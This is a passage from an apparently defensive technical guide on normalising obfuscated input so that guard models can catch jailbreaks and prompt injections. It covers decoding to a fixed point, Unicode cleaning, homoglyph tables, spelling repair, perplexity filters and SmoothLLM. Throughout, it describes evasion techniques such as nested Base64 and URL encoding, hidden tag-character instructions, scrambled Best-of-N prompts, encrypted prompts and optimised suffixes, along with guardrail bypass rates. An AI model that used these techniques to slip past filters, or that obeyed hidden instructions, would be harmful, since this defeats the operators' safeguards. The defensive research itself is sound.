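The decoder stops at the third round because it has reached a fixed point, a text that further decoding leaves unchanged. A program that tried Base64 once and then URL encoding once would have stopped at the first result, and a filter searching for "onion" would have found nothing. The detector in *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) decodes only Base64 and only once, so it would probably miss this string too.

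MITRE warns programmers not to decode the same input twice, because a program that decodes input, checks it and then decodes it again can reveal something the check never saw. A decoding loop that finishes before the check avoids this problem as long as nothing decodes the text afterwards. A website's programmer can ensure that, but a language model may decode text on its own. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), which tested a family of AI agents, found that the model often recovers an encoded instruction while interpreting a request. It recommends decoding and scanning nested content before the agent accepts the task.

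Decoders can also mistake ordinary text for encoded text. The word "soup" contains only valid Base64 characters, but decoding it gives three bytes that are not readable text. The loop should therefore keep a result only if it is readable, and should scan the original text and the result of each decoding step in case a wrong guess has destroyed something. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) similarly recommends treating decoded content as untrusted until another check has classified it.

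Some decoders would keep the loop running forever. ROT13, one of the seven encodings that CASCADE handles, replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Applying it twice restores the original, so a loop that included it would switch between two texts and never reach a fixed point. The defender can avoid this by screening a ROT13 copy of the text outside the loop.

A pipeline should limit the number of decoding rounds, the total size of the decoded text and the time spent on it. Common compression methods can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a one-megabyte upload might expand to a gigabyte, and it could contain further compressed files. Guard models need protection too, since *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes inputs that overload guards that reason at length.

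Content that is still encoded when the loop reaches a limit should not pass automatically, because an attacker could then evade the check by adding one more layer than the limit allows. *CASHEWS* (2026), a tool that looks for malicious code in software packages, shows one alternative. Its decoding loop skipped a Base64 string containing compressed data, and the tool then shortened the string before passing the code to a model. The model's maliciousness score for the package rose from 0.3 to 0.9, possibly because the long string had been a distraction. This single example suggests that removing unreadable content can improve the model's judgement.

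Scanners in recent research still have gaps at this step. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, built a defence for the Agent Payments Protocol, a system that lets AI agents shop and pay for people. One part scans sellers' product descriptions for hidden instructions. They report its coverage as follows:

| Form of the text | Result | Suggested repair |
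|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | Detected | |
| Invisible zero-width characters | Detected | |
| HTML codes for characters | Detected | |
| Full-width Latin letters | Detected | |
| Prose in six languages other than English | Detected | |
| Text inside code blocks | Detected | |
| Text inside HTML or XML comments | Detected | |
| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly detected | Join the fragments |
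| Base64 | Missed | Decode it first |
| URL encoding | Missed | Decode it first |
| Several encodings combined | Not tested | Decode to a fixed point and scan at every level |

The two misses are among the easiest to fix. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that its Base64 step adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per request. The scanner is also only a secondary layer of this defence, which relies mainly on checking that the final purchase matches what the seller displayed.

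### Bypasses that normalisation does not reach

A competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine learning security shows the limits of cleaning. Teams hid a secret in a model's instructions and defended it with further instructions and two filters, and other teams then tried to extract it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers broke all 44 accepted defences at least once. Only about 4% of the 137,063 chats succeeded, which is another case of attacks that rarely work succeeding through many attempts.

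Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, sorts the successful bypasses into four classes. Three change the form of the text by presenting it as program code, writing characters as numbers, or splitting words into pieces. The fourth presents the request as part of an acceptable task, such as testing. Maloyan concludes that normalisation neutralises the first three but does nothing against the fourth, which works through meaning. For the fourth, Maloyan recommends strictly separating the operator's instructions from the user's text, but current models don't reliably enforce this separation.

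The claim about the other three is probably overstated if it refers to input alone. In Maloyan's examples, the altered text appears in the model's answer, and the competition's filters also worked on answers, so a defender would need to normalise the output as well. Maloyan reports that layered defences cut the attack success rate from about 90% to between 15% and 25%, but that no combination of filters blocked all four classes.

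Encryption also defeats input cleaning. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, August 2026) reported instructions that became readable only when the AI system decrypted them, after the input checks had finished. If the decryption happens in a tool that the operator controls, the operator can send the decrypted text back through the pipeline before the model acts on it. If it happens inside the model, the operator has to monitor the model as it answers. *TrajGuard* (2026) does this by monitoring the model's internal vectors, but about 14% of enciphered requests still succeeded against it.

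Extra decoding cannot close this gap completely. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Fairoze and colleagues that no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate all adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Normalisation is still useful because it removes the easy disguises. *The Framing Gap* (2026) argues that an attacker must then find an encoding that the defender cannot reduce to standard form, which is harder and more conspicuous.

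### Clean silently, reject or flag

When the comparison shows a suspicious difference, the service can clean the text without comment, reject the request, or flag it for closer screening.

Silent cleaning is best for small changes that the software can undo with confidence, such as random capitals or one obvious typo. It doesn't interrupt ordinary users or reveal to attackers which alteration the service detected. But it can change the meaning of the prompt. In the work on robots, removing punctuation could damage the name of an object, and choosing the closest listed command could turn a valid instruction into a different one. A chatbot that silently changes "form" to "from" makes the same kind of error, and the user may not find out why the answer is odd.

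Rejection is the easiest response to build correctly, because nothing ambiguous reaches the model. It suits oversized files, broken formats and text that is still encoded at the depth limit. Rejecting all strange-looking text would turn away too many legitimate users. The payment scanner raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, but it flagged 12% of 50 harmless texts chosen for their variety, such as developer documentation and Hebrew policy pages. With so few texts, the true rate could be from about 6% to 24%. If a service rejects a request, it should tell the user what to change, so that an honest user can resend it.

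Flagging sends doubtful requests to a slower guard model or a person for a second look. It suits large differences best, since many badly scrambled messages are harmless, but the second look can take a lot of time or labour. CASCADE referred 68.5% of its test inputs to a person. Most of those inputs were attacks, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer referrals, but the reported rates imply that it also referred about one harmless input in ten. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would need about 100,000 human reviews a day. In another configuration, a local language model reviewed 32.6% of the inputs at 2.5 seconds each, which is more practical but still a noticeable delay.

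These referrals also make published error rates hard to compare. CASCADE's false-positive rate is 11.70% if a referral counts as an error and 1.51% if only a refusal does. Both figures matter to an operator who plans to send flagged requests to a person, since the first indicates the workload and the second the number of users turned away.

A service can use all three responses, choosing between them by how much the text changed and how likely the cleaned version is to be correct. It should always log the raw input, each decoded version, the rule that flagged the input and the final action. Since the log includes users' private messages, the operator should restrict access to it and delete old entries.

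Designers can also learn from good logs that their pipeline does not work as they believe. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read their own system's individual records, they found that the pipeline contained a different rule module from the one they had tested separately. That module's blocking threshold had produced refusals only among the first 48 of 5,000 inputs. In the configuration without the reviewing model, every later refusal came from a check that was designed for the model's answers but that the pipeline had run on a copy of the input.

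## Cleaning characters: invisible symbols, look-alike letters and Unicode forms

After decoding a message, a service can convert its characters to a standard form. This repairs text that looks normal on screen but contains different characters from those a filter searches for.

### Code points and invisible characters

Unicode gives each character a number called a code point. Programmers write code points in hexadecimal, a number system with sixteen digits, after the prefix "U+". The Latin letter "a" is U+0061. The Cyrillic letter "а", used in Russian, is U+0430, and most fonts draw the two identically. Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs.

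In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, the Latin "o" takes one byte and the Cyrillic "о" takes two. A tokeniser works from these codes, not shapes, so "soup" with a Cyrillic "о" reaches the model as an unfamiliar string, and a word filter finds no match. Ordinary text-analysis software can also miscount words in text with unusual characters. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) gives an example sentence, containing an emoji and some homoglyphs, that a reader would count as eight words. One program counted nine and two others counted 13.

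Other code points usually have no visible shape at all. Three groups matter for cleaning:

- Format characters control how their neighbours join or break. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks a place where a line may end, and the zero-width joiner (U+200D) fuses its neighbours into one shape.
- Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) include an invisible copy of every printable ASCII character. The invisible "A", for example, is U+E0041. Unicode created them to label the language of a text, a use it has since largely dropped.
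- Variation selectors choose how the character before them looks. After a heart, U+FE0F asks for the colourful emoji and U+FE0E for the plain symbol.

People cannot see invisible characters, but software that reads the raw text receives them. Microsoft (2026) explains that an attacker can therefore write instructions in tag characters on a web page or in an email, and an AI assistant may decode and follow them.

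### The four normalisation forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences represent the same character and should always look the same, such as "é" written as one code point or as two. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that share a basic meaning but may look different, such as the ligature "ﬁ", which is a single character, and the two letters "fi".

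For each kind of equivalence, software can either split characters into their parts or split them and then recombine the parts, which gives four forms. In the forms' names, D stands for decomposition and C for composition. K stands for compatibility because C was already used for composition.

| Form | "é" | Ligature "ﬁ" | Cyrillic "а" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | U+0065 U+0301 | U+FB01 | U+0430 |
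| NFC | U+00E9 | U+FB01 | U+0430 |
| NFKD | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0430 |
| NFKC | U+00E9 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0430 |

All four Unicode normalisation forms begin by using a table to split each character until it can't be split further. They then sort any accents into a fixed order. NFC and NFKC finish by recombining letters and accents wherever Unicode has a single character for the pair.

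The Unicode Consortium suggests NFC or NFD for exact comparison and NFKC or NFKD for the loose matching that a filter needs. NFKC turns full-width letters (wide versions used beside Chinese and Japanese characters) into ordinary letters, a circled "①" into "1", and a no-break space into an ordinary space.

NFKC's main limit is that it leaves some look-alike and invisible characters unchanged, as the last column of the table shows. It keeps the Cyrillic "а" because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a", however similar they look. It also keeps zero-width spaces, tag characters and variation selectors.

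Text made only of ASCII characters passes through all four Unicode normalisation forms unchanged. The alterations used in the Best-of-N study keep an English request within ASCII, so NFKC leaves "PlsEae SEnd mE tHe rcEPie" as it is. Repairing scrambled or shifted letters requires a different method.

### Confusables and skeletons

The Unicode Consortium's Technical Standard 39 deals with homoglyphs. Its confusables table assigns many characters a prototype, the character or characters that represent everything of that shape. For example, the prototype of the Cyrillic "а" is the Latin "a".

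To compare two strings, a program builds a skeleton of each. It converts each string to NFD, removes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype and applies NFD again. If the skeletons match, a reader could confuse the strings.

The word "cocoa" can be written entirely in Cyrillic letters (U+0441 U+043E U+0441 U+043E U+0430). It has the same skeleton as the Latin word, so a filter that compares skeletons recognises it. A filter that only looks for words mixing two alphabets would miss it, because all the letters are Cyrillic. The standard therefore treats these whole-script confusables separately from mixed-script ones.

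Converting text to a skeleton can alter ordinary words. The table gives "m" the prototype "rn", since the two look alike in many fonts, so "modern" and "modem" both become "rnodern". A filter has to convert its own word list the same way before comparing, and it will occasionally confuse two real words. The MetaCPAN documentation for one implementation describes skeletons as unsuitable for display, storage or transmission. They are also unsuitable as input to a language model, which would receive "lernon" instead of "lemon".

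### The cleaning procedure

For text that a model will read, a pipeline needs steps that alter the text less than the skeleton does. The order below extends the one tested in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026). The example is the word "soup" containing a zero-width space, a Cyrillic "о", a tag character, a full-width "u" and a variation selector, followed by two kinds of space.

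| Step | Code points afterwards |
|---|---|
| Text as received | U+0073 U+200B U+043E U+E0020 U+FF55 U+FE0F U+0070 U+00A0 U+0020 |
| 1. Remove unneeded format characters | U+0073 U+043E U+E0020 U+FF55 U+FE0F U+0070 U+00A0 U+0020 |
| 2. Remove tag characters | U+0073 U+043E U+FF55 U+FE0F U+0070 U+00A0 U+0020 |
| 3. Remove unneeded variation selectors | U+0073 U+043E U+FF55 U+0070 U+00A0 U+0020 |
| 4. Map look-alike letters | U+0073 U+006F U+FF55 U+0070 U+00A0 U+0020 |
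| 5. Apply NFKC | U+0073 U+006F U+0075 U+0070 U+0020 U+0020 |
| 6. Collapse repeated spaces | U+0073 U+006F U+0075 U+0070 U+0020 |

Variation selectors need a separate step because Unicode puts them in the same category as accents. A program that deletes only format characters will miss them.

Invisible characters go first because a zero-width space between an "e" and its accent would stop NFKC from combining the two. Spaces come last because the no-break space in the example doesn't become an ordinary space until step 5.

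Step 4 should use a short table of common look-alikes rather than the full confusables table, which maps "ſ", the long "s" of old printed books, to "f" and would turn "ſoup" into "foup". If step 4 leaves "ſ" unchanged, NFKC correctly turns "ſoup" into "soup".

A few look-alikes appear only after NFKC. The mathematical bold alpha, for example, becomes an ordinary Greek alpha, which the look-alike table can then turn into "a". The pipeline should therefore repeat the cleaning steps until nothing changes, as it does with decoding. It also makes sense to run cleaning and decoding in one loop, because an invisible character inside a Base64 string can prevent the decoder from recognising the string.

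A service that builds a prompt from several parts should clean the whole prompt after joining them, because joining two strings that are each in NFKC can produce one that is not. This can happen when the second string begins with a combining accent that attaches to the last letter of the first.

Deleting tag characters protects the model but discards evidence of any hidden message. Each tag character's code is an ASCII character's code plus E0000, so the software can subtract that amount to recover the message, then pass it to the guard model and the log.

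Deleting zero-width spaces can also join words. If a sender used one in place of an ordinary space, "onion soup" becomes "onionsoup". Replacing each one with an ordinary space would instead split words that had one in the middle. A word filter is fast enough to check both versions.

### How much of the text comes back

In an October 2026 study, Shill and Nandi measured this on nine detectors of AI-written text. They altered human-written and machine-written documents from two English collections and ran the detectors on them. They set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of unaltered human documents as machine-written, and kept it fixed throughout.

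The similarity score measured the overlap in three-character sequences between each document and its original. With zero-width characters inserted, the score was 0.000, which suggests that these characters separated nearly every letter from the next. After cleaning it was 0.999, and 97% of the documents matched the original exactly. The other 3% differed only because NFKC had also changed characters that were in the original.

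Cleaning also greatly reduced false positives. The worst affected of the nine detectors on this collection, which scores how predictable text is to a language model, flagged 98.5% of the altered human documents as machine-written before cleaning and 1.0% after. Some detectors instead stopped recognising machine-written text. All nine returned to their normal performance after cleaning.

Look-alike letters were harder to restore. Cleaning raised similarity from 0.118 to 0.988, but only 31% of documents were restored exactly. The rest fell short only because the researchers' table of 47 pairs included the Greek look-alike of capital "I" but not the Cyrillic one. Detection still recovered to between 86% and 104% of its normal level.

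A bigger table is not simply better. Shill and Nandi also tried the 1,861 entries in the full confusables list that lead to ASCII characters:

| | 47 pairs | 1,861 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted letters reversed, first collection | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Substituted letters reversed, second collection | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered documents changed, first collection | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Unaltered documents changed, second collection | 0.8% | 2.0% |
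| Detectors with more false accusations on unaltered text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The researchers prefer the short table. It had an advantage on the first collection because they built it to cover the substitutions there. In the second collection, it left more than a third of the substituted letters in place, and an attacker who knew the table could avoid it by using only letters it doesn't include. A service could use the short table for the text it gives the model and the full one for skeleton comparison, where changes to harmless text do less damage.

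The study did not test jailbreaks or guard models, but its result on restored text should still apply to both, since the cleaning does not depend on what the text asks for. When cleaning recovers the exact original, a guard model receives the same tokens as for the plain request and should give the same verdict. The figures for false accusations do not apply, because they depend on how the detectors tested work. Cleaning also did not undo synonym substitutions.

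Guardrails have needed this kind of cleaning. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) altered the characters of known attacks in various ways. Six commercial and open guardrails missed the altered attacks at average rates from about 20% to 92%, depending on the guardrail and the type of attack.

### Keep the altered copies in the training data

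Cleaning a guard model's training data in the same way can backfire. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, where they trained detectors of AI-written text on raw or cleaned documents and tested each on raw and cleaned input. Cleaning a sample of 1,892 training documents left only 1,223 distinct texts. The other 35.4% of the documents were altered copies that became duplicates of their originals, so a detector trained on the cleaned set never saw those alterations.

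The table gives the share of altered machine-written documents that the detectors caught when their thresholds allowed 1% false accusations.

| Training data | Input | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Raw | 11.05% | 1.12% |
| Raw | Raw | 85.78% | 73.80% |
| Raw | Cleaned | 96.98% | 96.98% |

The last two rows come from the same trained model, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the gain from cleaning the input. On two collections of ordinary English without such alterations, cleaning made no measurable difference.

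Cleaning the training data does severe harm only when the detector receives raw text. With cleaned input, the detector trained on raw data caught 96.57% of machine-written documents across all types of alteration, and the one trained on cleaned data caught 94.52%. That gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, since three runs of a single design differed by up to 10.68 points. Still, cleaning always misses something, and a guard model trained on altered text is more likely to cope with what remains.

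### From prompt injection to phishing

Invisible characters are also a problem outside AI. Microsoft had built a search for tag characters in email to find prompt injections. On February 8, 2026, it matched about 21,000 messages, and the next day more than 1.3 million. These were phishing emails offering business loans. The senders had put one invisible tag character inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise the words. The messages that Microsoft sampled contained no hidden instructions for an AI assistant.

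The volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on February 26, fell almost to zero every weekend, and dropped sharply after May 15. The trick seems to have had little effect against Microsoft, whose other defences, such as checks on sender reputation and links, flagged over 99% of the messages. A chatbot often has less information about who is writing to it and depends more on reading the text correctly.

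Microsoft advises defenders to "normalize before you match" and to apply the same cleaning to text before an AI system reads it. It also recommends treating tag characters, which spammers can use to make messages look harmless, as a warning sign because they are rare in ordinary email.

### What cleaning costs legitimate users

Microsoft's first search also matched harmless messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales. The Welsh flag emoji consists of a black flag (U+1F3F4), five tag characters that spell "gbwls" and a tag that ends the sequence, so removing the tags leaves a black flag.

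Many other emoji depend on invisible characters. Di Cristofaro breaks down the emoji of a woman juggling with medium skin tone into five code points: a juggler, a skin tone, a zero-width joiner, a female sign and a variation selector. Without the joiner, the female sign appears separately after the juggler. The meaning is usually still clear, but a user who asks a chatbot to edit a message will notice the damage.

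In some languages, removing invisible characters can misspell words. Persian letters normally connect to their neighbours, and writers use the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) to keep certain parts of a word apart. The Persian for "a letter" (the kind one posts) contains this character, and without it the word can mean "names of". In Sinhala, the usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner, and Hindi and Malayalam also use joiners to choose between letter shapes.

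Mady and colleagues' cleaning removes every format character, including joiners. It also strips accents, which would turn the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), a word a filter might well block. They tested it only on English and leave open whether it would work for other scripts. Shill and Nandi's data was also in English, so neither study measured how much cleaning disadvantages speakers of other languages.

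Look-alike mapping works worst for languages that use the look-alikes as normal letters. Shill and Nandi's short table has entries for the capital and small Cyrillic "а", but none for the small "н". It would therefore change only the first and last letters of the Russian name "Анна" to Latin, producing the kind of mixed-alphabet word that the cleaning is meant to repair.

A rule that rejects every word with mixed scripts would block words that people write that way on purpose. Fans of the band Korn often type "KoЯn", with a Cyrillic letter. Engineers write "kΩ" for a thousand ohms, with a Latin and a Greek letter. The normal Japanese word for a T-shirt, "Tシャツ", combines a Latin letter with katakana.

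NFKC can also change the meaning of mathematical notation. It turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "2⁵ = 32" becomes "25 = 32" and a student who asks whether the equation is right gets the wrong answer. It also turns bold mathematical letters into plain ones, although the two often stand for different quantities. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

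Most program code is ASCII, which NFKC leaves unchanged. But NFKC would turn a command that replaces the ligature "ﬁ" with "fi" into one that replaces "fi" with "fi", which does nothing. Collapsing spaces in step 6 is more dangerous. Python uses the spaces at the start of a line to group commands, so collapsing them could break a program or change what it does.

### Rules by script and context

Software can avoid most of this damage by checking a character's neighbours before changing it. Unicode records which script each character belongs to, so the check takes little computing. For joiners, a service can adapt the rules in Unicode Technical Standard 39, which limits them to certain contexts in identifiers such as usernames.

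| Item | Leave it alone | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | Between connecting letters in Arabic script (which Persian uses), or after the sign that removes a consonant's vowel in Indic scripts | Delete it |
| Zero-width joiner | After that same sign in Indic scripts, or in an emoji sequence on Unicode's list | Delete it |
| Zero-width space | In scripts without spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer | Delete it, and check a copy with a space in its place |
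| Direction marks | In text with Hebrew or Arabic letters | Delete them |
| Tag characters | In the exact sequences for the three flags | Decode them for the guard model, delete them and flag the message |
| Variation selectors | Singly, after a character that Unicode lists as accepting that selector | Delete them, and flag long runs |
| Look-alike letters | In a word written wholly in one script, when the words around it use that script too | Map them to the script of most letters in the word, or of the sentence if the whole word is out of place |
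| Compatibility characters | In mathematics and code, where NFC is safer | Apply NFKC |
| Repeated spaces | In code, tables and poetry | Collapse them |

The look-alike rule works in both directions. A Russian word with one Latin "c" should become fully Cyrillic. Such mixed words are a common typing mistake because the Latin "C" and the Cyrillic "С" share a key on Russian keyboards. The rule also catches the word "cocoa" typed entirely in Cyrillic letters in an English sentence.

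It doesn't work for a message that contains only that word, or for a sentence split evenly between two scripts. Software also can't always detect whether a short line is code. In such cases the service can screen both a fully cleaned copy and a lightly cleaned one, then give the model the lightly cleaned copy so that Persian text keeps its correct spelling.

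## Repairing scrambled and misspelt text

Unicode cleaning can't repair "PlsEae SEnd mE tHe rcEPie fOr oINon sovp", because every character is already ordinary. Zhang and colleagues added lower-casing to such cleaning, and it still merged none of the altered copies in their test.

Researchers still test guard models with these changes. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) combined them with two others that also use ordinary characters, replacing letters with digits ("s0up") and putting spaces inside key words ("s o u p").

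### Reducing 7,680 forms to one

Software has to work on words to recognise that two altered copies are the same request. A single word can take many forms. The middle letters of "weather" (e, a, t, h and e) can be arranged in 60 ways, half the 120 possible with five different letters, because swapping the two e's makes no difference. Each of the word's seven letters can also be upper or lower case, which allows 2⁷ = 128 patterns, so the word has 60 × 128 = 7,680 possible forms.

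Case folding, which turns every letter into lower case, leaves 60 forms of "weather". The software can merge these by giving each a key made of its first letter, its middle letters in alphabetical order and its last letter, much as Sperduti and Moreo did. All 60 have the key w-aeeht-r, so they merge into one. For the whole soup request, case folding reduces the more than 100 trillion forms to 13,824, and the keys reduce those to one.

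A filter can detect scrambled words without rewriting the text. OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention*, a guide from a non-profit security organisation, includes sample code that flags a word if it has the same first and last letters as a blocked word and the same letters between them in a different order.

The key is the same for words that differ only in the order of their middle letters. "Trial" and "trail" both become t-air-l. A filter with "trial" on its list would flag a question about a hiking trail, and a program that rewrites the prompt would have to guess which word the user meant. Names can also share a key with ordinary words, as "Brian" and "brain" do.

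Shifting characters to a neighbouring code does more damage. At the Best-of-N rate of 0.06 per character, a seven-letter word has about a 65% chance (0.94⁷) of staying unchanged. The soup request has 40 characters including spaces, so only about 8% of copies (0.94⁴⁰) stay unchanged. In the other 92%, at least one word no longer has its usual key. A single shifted letter can give "weather" any of about a dozen other keys, and a space can become an exclamation mark that joins two words. The defender can accept keys that nearly match, but then more innocent words will match by mistake.

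### Dictionary correction

An ordinary spelling corrector handles moved letters better. For each word it doesn't know, it searches a dictionary for words a few edits away, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one letter or swaps two neighbouring letters. It then picks the closest candidate, or the most common one if several are equally close. Many correctors search no further than two edits, because the number of candidates grows quickly with each additional edit.

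Heavy scrambling defeats this method, as these examples show:

| Typed | Meant | Words with the same key | Closest words within two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| whtaeer | weather | weather | whatever |
| tairl | trail | trial, trail | tail |
| sovp | soup | none | soup, soap, sop |

"Whtaeer" is three edits from "weather" but only two from "whatever", so the corrector chooses the wrong word with some confidence. The key correctly gives "weather" but fails on "sovp".

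A defender can combine the methods by trying the key first and the corrector second. Knowing how the attacker alters text also helps. If the attacker shifts each character's code by at most one, "sovp" can come from "soup" but not from "soap", because "v" is next to "u" but not to "a". An attacker can defeat this rule by shifting codes by two, so the defender should keep a general corrector as a fallback.

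Neither method handles an alteration that produces another real word, which can be corrected only by using the rest of the sentence. For example, a corrector that skips words in its dictionary will leave "form" unchanged even when the user meant "from".

### Recognising words from their context

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) trained a small neural network to correct misspelt words using the rest of the sentence. For each word, the network received the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters between. It processed the sentence in both directions and predicted the intended word at each position. The researchers trained it on movie reviews with automatically generated misspellings.

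They then made one random edit inside most words of four or more letters. The best version of their recogniser got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 11.2% for After the Deadline, the best free spelling corrector they found. This test was easier than Best-of-N text in one respect, because the first and last letters never changed.

The recogniser also protected a classifier that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The classifier was right 90.3% of the time on clean text. One carefully chosen edit per review cut its accuracy to 45.8%. The recogniser raised it to 75.0%, and the spelling corrector raised it to 67.0%.

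When the recogniser met a word outside its vocabulary, it could leave the word as typed, pass it to a second network with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with "a". Using the second network gave the lowest word error rate, but replacement with "a" protected the classifier better, with 75.0% accuracy against 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different outputs an attacker can produce. For classifiers that read characters or pieces of words, 100 altered sentences led to about 30 different outputs when unknown words stayed as typed, and about 11 when they became "a".

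A defender comparing repair methods should count distinct outputs as well as wrong words, because a Best-of-N attacker depends on each copy being a new attempt.

In a second task, which asked whether two sentences meant the same, replacing unknown words lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser changed names that were spelt correctly. A guard model could perhaps still work with these errors in its own copy of a prompt, but the answering model could not, since "Who is Siobhan?" might become "Who is a?"

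### Rewriting the request with a language model

Today's language models can handle far more words than the 2019 recogniser and use context better, so having one restore the text is now the obvious approach. Most published tests used paraphrasing instead, against a different kind of attack called an optimised-suffix attack, in which a program adds apparently meaningless text to the end of a request and keeps adjusting it until the model complies.

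In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase such requests before three small models answered them. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Answering model | With suffix | With suffix, after paraphrase | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
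| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing made the first two models respond as they did to the plain request. It did little for Alpaca, which answered nearly all harmful requests anyway. Repairing scrambled text has the same limit because it only turns a disguised request into a plain one, which the answering model or a guard model still has to refuse.

The paraphrasing model also has to read the altered request, and it may respond to the request rather than paraphrase it. GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, which is why Alpaca's figure fell slightly below the rate for plain requests. It also occasionally answered harmless prompts instead of rewriting them. Vicuna then received the answer as if the user had written it, and thanked the user for the information. Partly for this reason, the quality of answers to harmless prompts fell by about 10% on Vicuna and 15% on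 Guanaco.

An attacker can target the paraphraser too. Jain and colleagues found an input that made a Llama 2 paraphraser return a ten-token attack string word for word. They had full access to the model's internals and expected the attack to be much harder without that access. A paraphraser is also vulnerable to prompt injection, so it may follow instructions in the prompt instead of paraphrasing them.

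The operator can reduce these problems by asking the repair model only for spelling corrections and checking the result. A faithful repair keeps most of the letters, so most repaired words should share a key with the original word or differ from it by a letter or two. An answer to the question or a refusal would fail that check, and the service can then flag the message instead of forwarding the wrong text. Like a guard model, the repair model should read scrambled text about as well as the model it protects.

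Spelling correction changes harmless prompts less than paraphrase does. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) compared the two with Vicuna, using several rewritten copies of each prompt. On a standard test of answer quality, Vicuna's answers beat a reference model's 86.9% of the time without rewriting, 81.9% with spelling correction and 76.0% with paraphrase.

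A language model can still repair too much. In one example, spelling correction turned a meaningless suffix into a request to consider "a proxy, LENGTH, dice, and quip formats". A repair model may likewise turn a badly scrambled sentence into something fluent that the user never meant, so fluent output is poor evidence that the repair was right.

### Splitting the text into different tokens

Retokenisation divides a text into different tokens without changing its characters. Jain and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the merges in byte-pair encoding. "Studying", normally one token, might reach the model as "study" and "ing". They hoped this would break up the exact token combinations that optimised suffixes depend on.

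Making the tokeniser skip 40% of merges worked only partly against the suffix attack. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Answers to harmless prompts also got worse, and the share of plain harmful requests that succeeded on Vicuna rose from 6% to 11%. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse properly tokenised requests but doesn't prepare them well for unusual splits.

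If so, retokenisation is a poor defence against scrambled text, which already reaches the model in odd fragments. Splitting it further doesn't recover any words and could weaken the model's refusal of ordinary requests.

### Measuring how unexpected the text is

Some defenders only try to detect altered text. The usual measure is perplexity, which describes how unexpected a text is to a language model. The model reads the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For n tokens,

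PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

One typo can greatly increase the perplexity of a short message. As an illustration, suppose a message has ten tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, which gives a perplexity of 20. If a misspelling turns one of those tokens into three fragments with probabilities of 1 in 5,000 each, the perplexity rises to about 80.

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of plain harmful requests. The filter caught at least 99% of the optimised suffixes on every model, but it also flagged 6.3% of harmless prompts on average. A second version checked the text in windows of ten tokens to catch strange passages within long messages. Its false positive rate averaged 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model used to measure perplexity.

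Heavily scrambled requests should score high too, because fragments like "rc" and "eipe" rarely follow each other. But harmless text can also score high. Typing errors produce the same fragments, and program code often contains invented names, long identifiers and symbols that a model trained mostly on prose rates as unlikely. If a language was rare in the training data, the model had few examples of what usually comes next, and the tokeniser may also break common words into many pieces. With a higher threshold, the filter flags less of this harmless text but lets through more requests that are only lightly scrambled.

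Fluent attacks don't raise perplexity. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, such as role-play scenarios, with six models. The filter flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds.

Perplexity is still useful for deciding which messages to check further. The service has to measure it on the raw text, since successful repair removes the signal, and can then send high-scoring messages to the repair model and a slower guard. Jain and colleagues suggest something similar because they consider it untenable to drop one harmless request in ten.

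### SmoothLLM: adding noise and taking a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, took the opposite approach to repair and added more noise. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20. In each one, change a fixed share of the characters at random by inserting new characters, replacing existing ones or overwriting one continuous stretch.
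2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge mark each answer as harmful or not, and take a majority vote.
4. Return a random answer from those that agree with the majority.

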